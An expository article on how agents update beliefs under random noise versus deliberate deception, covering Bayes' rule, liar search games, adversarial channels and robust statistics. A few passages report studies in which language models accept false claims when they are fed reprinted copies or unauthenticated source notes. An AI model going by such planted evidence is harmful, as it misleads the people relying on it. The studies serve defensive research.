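# Random error and deliberate deception in how AI agents update beliefs

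## Random error, deliberate deception and belief updating

Belief updating is the process by which an agent changes what it takes to be true in response to new information. The agent may be a person, a program that estimates the state of a power grid, or a language model that reads documents and then acts on them. Some of the information is usually wrong, and theories of updating differ in what they assume about why. It may be wrong by accident, as when a sensor drifts, a witness misremembers, or a stray pulse flips a bit. Or somebody may have chosen it to make the agent hold a false belief or take a bad action. A method that handles accidental errors well can fail badly when somebody chooses the errors, even if there are no more of them.

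When applied to software, the word "belief" should be understood in a limited sense. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for evidence-based commitments that guide what a system does next, without claiming that language models believe things as people do. The mathematics requires even less, only that the agent assign a probability to each hypothesis.

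### Bayes' rule and what a likelihood assumes

It is convenient to write that number as odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, then takes one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the agent's updated probability is its posterior. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a coin that is either fair or double-headed. A thousand heads in a row are certain with the double-headed coin and have probability 1/2^1000 with the fair one, so they multiply the odds on "double-headed" by 2^1000, whatever those odds were before. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

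A likelihood is a claim about how an observation came about. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. A contestant who considers only that the car is not behind door 3 will give doors 1 and 2 equal odds. But the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, whereas he could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses at random when he has a choice, his action is twice as likely with the car behind door 2, so the contestant should switch. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* traces such mistakes to reasoning over a list of ways the world might be, when the agent needs a longer list that also covers what the informant would have said in each. The paper shows that the shorter list gives the right answer only under a condition that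 holds rather infrequently. However, the agent often does not know the probabilities to put in the longer list.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a factory has closed, and reads three reports that it has. Each reporter works alone and would write "closed" with probability 80% if the factory has closed and 20% if it has not. Each report is four times as likely if the factory has closed, so the three together multiply the odds of closure by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. An agent that started at even odds is now 98.5% sure. Now suppose one person who wants people to believe the factory has closed wrote all three reports under different names, and would have written them whether or not it had closed. The reports then have probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should stay at 50%.

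The agent reads the same words whether the reports come from independent reporters or a single interested author, and it usually does not know which. Even a small suspicion of a single author greatly weakens the evidence. If the agent gives that possibility a 10% probability, whether or not the factory has closed, the three reports multiply the odds by about 5. Further agreement weakens the evidence more. Ten unanimous reports multiply the odds by only about 2, because ten independent reporters with a 20% error rate would seldom all agree.

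Many real sources are neither fully independent nor the work of a single author. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built small artificial worlds in which each report is right 65% of the time and reports from one source share errors to varying degrees. They calculated exactly how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, which is 3 independent reports if the errors are unrelated, 1.7 and 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 if the reports are copies. They then told language models to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but where the errors were unrelated, this moved their answers further from the correct posterior because it discarded valid evidence. Discounting repeated reports is therefore no safer as a blanket rule than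 counting them all.

Some models treat copies of a report as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people. With one report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the lies and the somewhat larger phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different invented outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Telling these two models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies when given the same note.

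That note was true, and the experimenters supplied it, but an author with a stake in what the reader believes can also supply notes. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) argues that claims about a source take no effort to make, and so carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. Yet *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh a message differently depending on the source and channel stated in it, even when nothing authenticates that statement.

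### Noise, oblivious opponents and adaptive opponents

Noise is error from a process that is not aimed at influencing the agent's beliefs. An opponent, often called an "adversary" in the literature, is anyone who chooses some of the agent's observations in order to make the agent's beliefs or actions worse. An opponent doesn't have to lie, because choosing which true observations reach the agent can be enough.

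Random error at a known rate is the easiest case, because the agent can include the rate in its likelihoods. If a faulty line flips 30% of the factory reports at random, the agent receives "closed" 62% of the time when the factory has closed and 38% of the time when it has not. The likelihood ratio of a report drops from 4 to about 1.6, so the agent needs more reports to reach the same confidence.

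An oblivious opponent has to fix the corruption before seeing the actual data. An adaptive opponent chooses it after seeing the data, the agent's rule or the agent's past responses. In the usual worst-case analysis, the errors may depend on the following:

| | The truth | The agent's rule | The actual data | The agent's private random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | no | no | no | no |
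| Oblivious opponent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adaptive opponent | yes | yes | yes | not those still to come |

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of how an adaptive opponent can do more than an oblivious one. An agent tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious opponent, who can only bias the coin beforehand, barely changes how often the agent accepts. An adaptive opponent can count the heads and then make the agent accept or reject by changing fewer than 100 tosses, a tiny share of a large sample.

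Nobody would use that rule, but the difference between random error and deliberate deception also matters in ordinary communication. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, studied a sender who transmits bits over a line on which an opponent may flip a fraction p of them. If the opponent knows the code but not the transmitted bits, the sender can communicate at exactly the same rate as over a line with random flips. At p = 1/4, that is about 0.19 bits of message per bit sent. An opponent who sees each bit as it is sent and immediately decides whether to flip it can reduce the rate at p = 1/4 to zero. If the opponent sees the bits after even a short delay, they do no more damage than random flips. In these results, the sender protects the message by making fresh, secret random choices in the code for each stretch of it, so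 the opponent cannot plan against the stretches still to come.

Private randomness also helps an agent that learns from a batch of data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method that withstands an oblivious opponent can be made to withstand the matching adaptive one. The agent collects a larger sample, lets the opponent corrupt it, and then runs the original method on a random subset. The larger sample may have to grow as the fourth power of the original size. Some increase is unavoidable, because in one simple counting task an adaptive opponent forces the agent to roughly square its sample size. The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many possible observations. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) describes a somewhat contrived problem of this kind that an agent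 can learn against an oblivious opponent but cannot learn against an adaptive one from any finite amount of data. The theorem also covers only an opponent who sees a single batch of data, not one who watches the agent respond over many rounds and adjusts.

### Why an opponent needs a budget

An opponent who can change everything can show the agent the same observations whatever the truth is. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and no cleverness on the agent's side will help. Every positive result therefore assumes a corruption budget, a limit on what the opponent may change: a share of the data, a number of sensors, the size of a perturbation. (The formal models of contamination differ mainly in whether the opponent may add, remove or replace data.)

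An opponent can stop the agent from learning anything with a budget far below 100%. In the factory example, honest reports read "closed" 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other. An opponent who may rewrite 30% of all reports can turn both figures into 50%, and the agent then learns nothing, however many reports it reads. Random flips at the same 30% rate leave the figures at 62% and 38%, and they erase the difference only at a rate of 50%.

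Information theorists reached the same condition by studying communication. *Tight List-Sizes for Oblivious AVCs under Constraints* (2020) restates a theorem that, if an opponent sees the whole transmission and can interfere without limit, the achievable rate is zero exactly when the channel lets the opponent make different messages confusable.

### Threshold, remaining error and price

Three quantities make it possible to compare problems as different as an average and a computer network.

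The breakdown threshold is the level of corruption above which nothing can be guaranteed about the resulting belief. For the factory, it is 30%. For a program that learns to classify examples, it depends on the accuracy required. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents Kearns and Li's theorem that a learner cannot guarantee an error rate of ε if an opponent controls a share ε/(1+ε) of its examples. An error target of 10% thus requires the opponent's share to stay below about 9%.

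Random error at a known rate usually averages out with enough data, but an opponent's errors may not. The Kearns and Li bound implies that an opponent who controls a share η of the examples can force an error of about η/(1−η), or 11% for a share of 10%, on learners that give one fixed answer to each input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a learner that randomises its answers can halve this error, and that no learner can do better. Randomising helps because the opponent's best move is to make the evidence on some important input look evenly split between two possible worlds. A fixed answer there is always wrong in one of those worlds, while a coin flip is wrong half the time in each.

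The price of robustness is the accuracy, speed or usefulness that an agent gives up to guard against an opponent who may not exist. Suppose the agent reading the factory reports wants protection against an opponent who can rewrite 20% of them. In the worst case, "closed" appears 60% of the time if the factory has closed and 40% if it has not, so each report of "closed" should multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. Three such reports then multiply the odds by 3.4 instead of 64. The agent needs eleven unanimous reports to reach 64, even if every reporter was honest.

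The statistician Peter Huber introduced this way of capping the influence of single observations, and showed in 1965 that it is minimax when the caps are well chosen, meaning that no other rule has a better worst case. The caps depend on the budget, which the agent has to guess. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found that for some pairs of hypotheses, a slight overestimate greatly increases the amount of data the agent needs. A slight underestimate can be much worse, because the sum of the test's two error rates can approach 1 as data accumulates, which is no better than ignoring the data.

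### The objection from the ideal Bayesian

A committed Bayesian may answer that none of this calls for a separate theory. Bayes' rule gave the correct result for the three reports in both situations, once the likelihoods were right. An opponent is one more process that produces observations, so the agent should put probabilities on what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and update as usual. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, do this for image classifiers and similar systems. They treat the attacker as a random channel between the true input and the one the system receives, with fixed random noise as the simplest special case. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that worst-case theory leads to expensive protection because it assumes an opponent who does the most damaging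 thing possible, when real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating.

The complaint has force, and the factory example shows how large the losses can be. But an accurate model of the opponent is hard to get. Banks and colleagues themselves call the probability of the opponent's action the hardest quantity to obtain, because a thinking opponent's action depends on what they expect the agent to do. An opponent's behaviour therefore changes with the rule the agent uses to interpret evidence, while a sensor's error rate does not. In their experiments on news, Metales and colleagues used a detector that links reports with closely matching text. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. The assumption that planted reports share their wording might be an accurate model of forgers when an agent adopts it, and a bad one as soon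 as the forgers find out.

An agent can also try to model its opponent's reasoning about it, but then the opponent's model of the agent has to include that, and so on. Game theorists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player learns to predict the others if its prior gives some probability to what they actually do. But when each player widens its set of hypotheses to take in the others, its own best strategy changes, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the new strategy may lie outside the others' sets. For two decades most results on the problem were negative. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) present a general solution, a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best Bayesian responses to the class. The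 ideal Bayesian is therefore coherent, but the construction is only limit-computable. A program can approximate it ever more closely but can never tell how close it has come, which limits its use to an agent that has to decide now.

Minimax rules avoid the regress by not predicting the opponent, though they still need an assumption about what the opponent knows. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat the agent as playing against a bookmaker who picks the true probabilities from a known set. If the bookmaker picks after seeing the agent's observation, the agent does best to update on it in the normal way. If the bookmaker has to pick beforehand, normal updating can be wrong, and in some problems the agent does best to ignore the observation. They also note that the minimax answer is often the same as the Bayesian answer under some particular prior,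 so the two approaches differ less in practice than the argument suggests. The Bayesian approach seems clearly better where opponents have stable habits and cannot see how the agent reads their messages. Where opponents can probe the agent and adjust, they can exploit a model fitted to their past behaviour.

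## Twenty questions with an answerer who errs or lies

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, each question can halve the list of candidates, so 20 questions are enough for a million objects. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently asked what happens when some answers are false. In this version, now called the Rényi-Ulam game, the agent asks the questions and knows roughly how many answers may be false, but not which ones. The false answers might come from a bad telephone line or from a player who wants the agent to fail, and the agent can't tell which from a single false answer.

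### A single lie

Ulam asked how many questions the agent needs to identify one of a million objects if the answerer may lie once. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that the number is 25, and *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

Fewer than 25 questions are not enough. If the agent asks q questions, each object can produce q + 1 different records of answers, one with no lie and one for each answer that could be the lie. No two objects can share a record, or the agent could not tell them apart. Only 2^q records are possible. With 24 questions, a million objects would need 25 million records, but fewer than 17 million are possible. With 25 questions, they need 26 million of about 33.6 million possible records.

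To succeed in 25 questions, the agent numbers the objects and asks about each of the 20 binary digits. One candidate then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The agent next asks whether the object is among a group containing the first candidate and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, at most ten candidates remain, and the answerer must have already used the lie, so four ordinary questions are enough to identify the object. If the answer is yes, the agent repeats this step with a smaller group.

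Each further lie also adds only a few questions. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, show that finding one of n objects when k lies are permitted takes roughly log2(n) + k log2(log2(n)) questions, which is a little over four extra questions per lie for a million objects. So few are needed because later answers tend to expose a lie. Suppose the number is 300,000 and the answerer denies that it is below 500,000. The agent moves to the upper half, where every true answer points to the bottom end. A long run of answers in one direction would be an unlikely coincidence, so the agent goes back and repeats the earlier question until the majority answer must be right. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) applies this version of the game, with a fixed number of lies, to forecasting.

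### Random errors at a known rate

A fixed number of lies becomes negligible in a long game. Errors that keep coming at a steady rate are more of a problem. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, below 1/2, independently of the others. In a game of Q questions about pQ answers will be wrong, and the number of ways to place that many errors is roughly 2^(H(p)Q), where

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

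is the binary entropy of p. It rises from 0 when there are no errors to 1 when half the answers are wrong. The counting argument from the single-lie game now requires n × 2^(H(p)Q) to be no more than 2^Q, which gives a leading cost of

Q ≈ log2(n) ÷ (1 − H(p)).

The number of questions the agent needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer provides. At a 10% error rate, an answer provides 0.53 bits, and the agent needs about 38 questions to identify one of a million objects. At 30% it needs about 168. At 40% an answer provides only 0.03 bits, and the agent needs about 690 questions.

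A simple Bayesian strategy comes close to this minimum. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, describe it for a search along an ordered list. The agent starts with equal probabilities, asks the question that splits its posterior in half, updates the probability of each object and repeats. After an even split, Bayes' rule multiplies an object's probability by 2(1 − p) if it fits the answer and by 2p if it doesn't. At a 40% error rate (p = 0.4), these factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so one answer changes the odds between an object that fits and one that doesn't by a factor of only 1.5.

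An exact split is often impossible, for instance when one object already has most of the probability. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) prove in *Noisy searching* that the number of questions needed is still the same to leading order. They also repair an earlier proof that had treated the answers to all questions on one side of the target as independent. Those answers were not independent, even though the errors were, because the agent had chosen each question based on earlier answers.

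The agent can make its chance of failure as small as it likes but never zero, because random errors could have produced any record of answers. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many more questions the agent needs for extra confidence when it may only ask comparisons, such as "is it below 500,000?". By their formula, each tenfold cut in the failure probability takes about 3 more questions at a 10% error rate, 14 at 30% and 57 at 40%.

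All this assumes that the error rate is the same for every question, but it often varies. For example, an experimenter looking for the dose that kills half a population gets the least informative results near that dose. Gretta and Price show that the Bayesian search may then fail to settle on one candidate, although it still spends a guaranteed share of its time on acceptable ones. They make a shortlist of candidates it visited and run a second search on that. With a billion candidates, this needed 2.3 times fewer queries than an ordinary search that repeats each question.

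### Three thresholds for a liar

Now suppose that an opponent who knows the object decides which answers are false, and may lie in up to a share r of them. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, asked when an agent with a free choice of yes-or-no questions can identify the object with certainty. They found three breakdown thresholds:

- 1/2, if the share of lies may not exceed r at any point in the game;
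- 1/3, if the rules cap only the total over the whole game;
- 1/4, if the liar also sees all the questions before answering any.

Below each threshold, the agent needs a number of questions proportional to log(n), but above it no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few objects.

The lowest threshold follows from a limit on how much the objects' true answers can differ. Once the list of questions is fixed, each object has its own string of true answers, which coding theorists call a codeword. If two codewords differ in D places, the liar can answer for one object in half of those places and for the other in the rest. The record then implies D/2 lies whichever object is the real one. To rule this out, the agent needs every pair of codewords to differ in more than a fraction 2r of the places. But a yes-or-no question can separate at most about half of all the pairs in a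 large collection, and it reaches that maximum when half the objects would get a yes. The average pair therefore differs in at most about half the places, and so does at least one actual pair, a limit known as the Plotkin bound. Lying in a quarter of the answers is then enough to make that pair indistinguishable.

An agent that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can do better, but the information theorist Elwyn Berlekamp showed in 1964 that a third of the answers is still enough to defeat it. The liar picks three candidates and always gives the answer that is true for at least two of them. Each answer then counts as a lie against at most one candidate. Take a game of 90 questions with 30 permitted lies. If the contradictions fall evenly, all three candidates end with no more than 30 and the agent cannot choose between them. The agent may try to make them fall unevenly.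 Suppose that after 70 questions the record implies 8 lies if the object is A, 30 if it is B and 31 if it is C. The liar now gives only answers that are true for B. Even if all 20 remaining answers are false for A, its count reaches only 28, so A and B both survive. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022), in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, give the general proof. (Networks that must agree despite hostile members also have a one-third limit, but for a different reason.)

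*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives a simple strategy that works whenever r, the share of answers that are lies, is below 1/3. Suppose the agent is told that the object is in the first half of the list and provisionally accepts this. It then asks whether the object is in the first quarter and hears no, and asks about the second quarter and hears no. The three answers cannot all be true, so the agent discards all three. Every discarded group contains at least one lie, so the liar can waste at most a share 3r of the questions, and the rest make progress. For a million objects and 30% lies, the strategy takes about 400 questions.

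The threshold rises to 1/2 under a running cap because the liar can no longer save up lies and tell them together. With a 40% cap, for example, the first two answers must be true. An agent can then repeat a question until one of the two answers would imply too many lies, but this takes many questions. Dhagat and colleagues cite a bound on the number of questions that grows as a power of n, about n^0.74 at a 40% cap, whereas freely chosen questions would keep it proportional to log(n).

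### How much of the gap is due to certainty

At a 40% error rate, an agent can overcome random errors with several hundred questions, but a liar who can answer up to 40% of all the questions falsely can prevent it from ever being certain of the answer. The comparison is not quite fair, because Spencer and Winkler require certainty, which random errors never allow. Ruzomberka, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback*, point out that requiring zero probability of failure is equivalent to requiring protection against the worst case, because chance could produce any pattern of errors within the limit that would fool the agent.

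But the agent still loses to the liar even if it needs only a high probability of success. Suppose the liar picks two decoys at random and uses Berlekamp's attack on those two and the real object. Whatever the agent asks, even if it chooses its questions by tossing coins, two of the three candidates would produce identical records of answers. Its final guess is therefore wrong for at least one of the three, and since each is equally likely to be the real object, the agent fails at least a third of the time. At an error rate of 40%, which lies between the two thresholds, the agent loses because the liar can place the errors after seeing each question, not because the agent must be certain.

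A Bayesian agent that assumes random errors may not notice that anything is wrong. With 400 lies for 1,000 questions, the liar can keep three candidates roughly level and still have lies left. Twenty lies in a row at the end, all favouring one decoy over the real object, multiply the odds between them by 1.5^20, or more than 3,000, and leave the agent almost sure of the wrong answer.

An agent can tolerate more lies if it only has to produce a shortlist. In *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, Gupta and Zhang (2024) proved that an agent allowed to name two candidates can withstand any share of lies below 3/7, or about 43%. At 40%, it can always cut a million objects down to two, and picking one of them at random is right half the time. They used a strategy that Spencer and Winkler devised for the original game, in which the agent ranks the objects by how many lies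 each would imply and asks whether the real one has an odd-numbered place in the ranking. For three candidates the threshold is at most 7/15, or about 47%. This strategy does not reach that bound, and nobody had found one that does.

Below one third, certainty can be surprisingly cheap. Ruzomberka and colleagues restate a formula by Berlekamp and Kamil Zigangirov for the information per answer when the agent insists on certainty against a capped total. Up to a share of (3 − √5)/4, about 19%, it equals 1 − H(r), exactly as for random errors. After that it falls in a straight line to zero at 1/3. For a million objects, the leading number of questions works out as follows:

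| Share of false answers | Random errors, high probability | Liar with a capped total, certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 38 |
| 20% | 72 | 72 |
| 30% | 168 | 287 |
| 40% | 690 | impossible |

These figures assume that the agent can ask any yes-or-no question. If it can ask only about single binary digits, it can still handle random errors at any rate below 50% by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. But a liar can put all the lies on one digit, so the agent has to ask about every digit more times than the total number of lies permitted. Numbering a million objects takes 20 binary digits, and by Dhagat and colleagues' formula, the threshold for lies then drops from 33% to just under 5%.

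The agent does better when answers carry more information than yes or no. In *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018), the agent points to a place in a network, and the answerer either confirms it as the target or names a neighbouring place that is closer. The agent can then find the target among n places within log2(n) ÷ (1 − H(r)) questions, for any share of lies r below 1/2. Berlekamp's attack no longer works, at least on three candidates in a row, because if the agent points to the middle one, "left", "right" and "here" each contradict two of the three, whereas a yes or no could contradict just one.

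### The same contrast in communication

The guessing game is also a model of communication over a line that sometimes flips bits. The object is the message, and the true answers are the bits the sender transmits. Claude Shannon treated the flips as random, while Richard Hamming allowed any pattern of flips up to a limit. If the liar sees all the questions first, the game corresponds to an ordinary code under Hamming's model. If the agent chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, the game corresponds to a code with feedback, in which the sender learns what the receiver got and adjusts the next bit.

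Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the achievable rate when errors are random and independent. When an opponent chooses the errors, as in Hamming's model, feedback raises the fraction of corrupted bits at which communication breaks down from 1/4 to 1/3. Gupta and colleagues found that the receiver only needs to send back a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the message length, in a fixed number of batches. But this feedback has to arrive intact. If the opponent can corrupt it too, the threshold is at most 2/7 of all the bits sent in both directions.

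Without feedback, an opponent under Hamming's model sees the whole transmission before choosing which bits to flip, whereas a causal opponent must decide on each bit knowing only the bits sent so far. Langberg, Jaggi and Dey (2009), in *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels*, showed that a causal opponent can still do a great deal of damage with an attack they call "wait-and-push". Suppose the opponent may flip a share p of the bits, and the sender transmits at a rate above 1 − 4p. The opponent waits until about 4p of the transmission remains, when many messages still fit what has been sent, and picks one of them at random. From then on, wherever the real transmission differs from the one for the chosen message, the opponent flips the bit with probability 1/2. By the Plotkin bound, there is a fair chance that the two differ in at most half of the remaining places, which is 2p of the whole, and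 flipping half of those uses the opponent's full share p. The receiver ends up with a string midway between the transmissions for two messages.

A causal opponent is no worse than random flips up to about p = 8%, according to the exact formula of Chen and colleagues, but the gap widens beyond that. At p = 20%, the sender can transmit 0.18 bits of message per bit sent against a causal opponent, compared with 0.28 under random flips, and at p = 25% the rate against the causal opponent falls to zero. Ruzomberka and colleagues still listed the exact rate against the more powerful opponent, who sees everything in advance, as an open problem in 2023. Langberg and colleagues note that the sender can achieve nearly the random-error rate even against that opponent by accepting a much weaker guarantee. The receiver narrows the message down to a short list and picks from it at random, which gives a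 fixed chance of being right however long the message is.

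## Estimating an average from partly corrupted data

When the observations are numbers, an opponent can also choose how wrong each one is, whereas a false answer in the guessing game can be wrong in only one way. Suppose an agent wants to estimate the average of a quantity whose genuine readings follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent knows the curve's shape but not its centre, and 10% of the readings it receives are outliers unrelated to the quantity.

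If a faulty instrument produces outliers at +20 or −20 with equal chance, they cancel out on average, so the mean of the readings still settles at 0, but more slowly. The variance of a reading rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20² = 40.9, so the agent needs about 41 times as many readings for the same accuracy. If an opponent instead puts all the outliers at +20, the mean settles at 0.1 × 20 = 2, and more data won't correct this error. Outliers at +2,000 would shift the mean by 200.

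### Why the median moves so little

The median is the middle reading once the agent has sorted them. To push it up as far as possible, the opponent puts every outlier somewhere above it, and how far above makes no difference. All the readings below the median m are then genuine. They must amount to half of the total, and genuine readings make up 90% of the total, so

0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5,

where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m = 0.14. For a small share ε of outliers, the shift is about √(π/2) × ε, or 1.25ε, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) derives.

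No other rule has a smaller worst-case error. If the true mean could be either −0.14 or +0.14, the two possible bell curves overlap so much that an opponent who supplies 10% of the readings can fill in the difference, so that the readings look the same in both cases. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.14 in one of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this argument to show that an opponent's errors, unlike random ones, leave some error in the estimate that no amount of data removes.

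On clean data, the median needs 57% more readings than the mean to be equally accurate. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, studied compromises between the two. One such estimator treats readings near the centre as the mean does but caps the influence of any reading more than 1.345 standard deviations away. It needs only about 5% more clean data than the mean to be equally accurate, and if 10% of the readings are outliers, they can shift it by at most about 0.18 standard deviations.

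Estimators with such a cap have bounded influence, so one reading, however extreme, can move them only by a limited amount. *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) reviews a basic tool for checking this, the influence curve, which plots the effect of one extra reading against its value. For the mean, the curve is a straight line that rises without limit. Like the capped estimators, the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging, has bounded influence. Members of a network can apply the same trimming to the values their neighbours send.

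Bounded influence limits the effect of any one outlier, but the effects of many can still add up. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines an estimator's breakdown threshold as the fraction of outliers at which its worst-case error becomes infinite, which is 50% for the median. The median's worst-case shift is 0.97 when 40% of the readings are outliers and 2.06 when 49% are.

### What the opponent may change

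The figure of 0.14 assumes that the opponent can add outliers but cannot choose which genuine readings go missing. Statisticians distinguish three models of contamination:

- Under Huber contamination, each reading is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a distribution that the opponent chose in advance.
- Under oblivious contamination, as Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, define it, the opponent also acts in advance but may coordinate the false readings with each other.
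- Under strong contamination, an adaptive opponent may replace any share ε of the readings.

An opponent with strong contamination replaces the lowest 10% of the readings with high ones. The median m then satisfies Φ(m) − 0.1 = 0.5, so it shifts by 0.25, and again no other rule has a smaller worst case. The opponent causes this shift by choosing which readings to remove, but doesn't need to see the data first. In a large sample, a policy fixed in advance of replacing every reading more than 1.28 below the true mean shifts the median by the same amount.

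The remaining error also depends on what the agent can assume about the genuine readings. According to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), the best possible error is proportional to ε for normal data, to ε√log(1/ε) for data whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and to √ε if the agent knows only that the variance is finite. At ε = 10%, these are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.32, up to constant factors. The error grows as the assumptions weaken because an opponent can remove a tail undetected. For example, if 10% of the genuine readings equal 3.2 and the rest equal 0, the high readings contribute 0.32 to the mean. An opponent can replace them all with zeros, and the agent then has no evidence that they existed.

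If the agent assumes nothing about how the clean data are distributed, it can fail completely. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a case in which a share ε of the readings exactly equal the mean and the rest are scattered. On clean data, the agent can find the mean by waiting until a value occurs twice. But an opponent who can replace a share ε of the readings can remove all those that equal the mean.

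### Averages in many dimensions

A reading is often a long list of numbers, such as the measurements from one patient or the features of one image. Suppose each list has 10,000 entries, and each entry of a genuine list is standard normal. The obvious method is to take the median of each entry across the lists. Corrupted lists can shift each median by 0.14, so the whole estimate can be a straight-line distance of 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 from the true mean.

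The opponent can achieve this with inconspicuous values. If every outlier has +1 in all 10,000 places, each lies at a distance of 100 from the true mean. So does nearly every genuine reading, because 10,000 random deviations of about 1 add up to the same distance. Discarding distant readings therefore doesn't help. The ordinary mean is off by 10 in this case, so the entry-by-entry median does worse than the mean it was meant to improve on.

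Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings, has an error that grows with √d in the same way, where d is the number of dimensions. The error of the Tukey median does not grow this way. The Tukey median is the point for which even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many readings as possible on the smaller side. By a formula that *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) quotes, 10% of added outliers can shift it by at most 0.28, whether there are two dimensions or 10,000, although its breakdown threshold under the same formula is one third instead of one half. Computing it is NP-hard, and every known method takes far too long once there are more than a few dimensions. For decades statisticians had to choose between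 methods that were too slow and methods whose error grew with the dimension.

Two groups of computer scientists found a way out in 2016. The main insight, as Diakonikolas and Kane present it, is that the agent doesn't have to find all the outliers, only those that move the average. If a share ε of outliers shifts the average by δ in some direction, they must lie about δ/ε away in that direction, which adds at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. A damaging conspiracy therefore leaves a trace that the agent can compute. The filtering algorithm works as follows:

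1. Compute the average and find the direction in which the readings vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what genuine data would show, return the average.
3. Otherwise, look only at positions along that direction, find a distance beyond which there are many more readings than a normal distribution allows, discard those readings and start again.

In the example, the outliers raise the variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from 1 to about 900. Along that direction, the outliers are at 100 and the genuine readings are within about 4 of zero, so one pass removes the outliers. Outliers scattered in random directions may remain, but their effects mostly cancel out.

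The filter's lasting error is proportional to ε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. Kamath cites evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove the extra logarithmic factor. In simulations, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) found that the errors of the mean, the geometric median and simple pruning all grew with the dimension, while the filter did almost as well as the mean of the clean readings alone. To use the filter, the agent needs to know how much genuine readings should vary. If it knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error rises to the order of √ε.

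### When seeing the data helps the opponent

For estimating a mean, an opponent who sees the readings has no real advantage. Canonne and colleagues note that finding the mean to within α takes on the order of d/α² readings against either an oblivious or an adaptive opponent. They then found a closely related task where adaptivity matters, which is to test whether the mean is zero or at least α away from it. Take a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and 1% corruption. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their formulas give 100,000 readings without corruption, about 215,000 against an oblivious opponent and 1,000,000 against an adaptive one. (Estimating the mean would take 100 million.)

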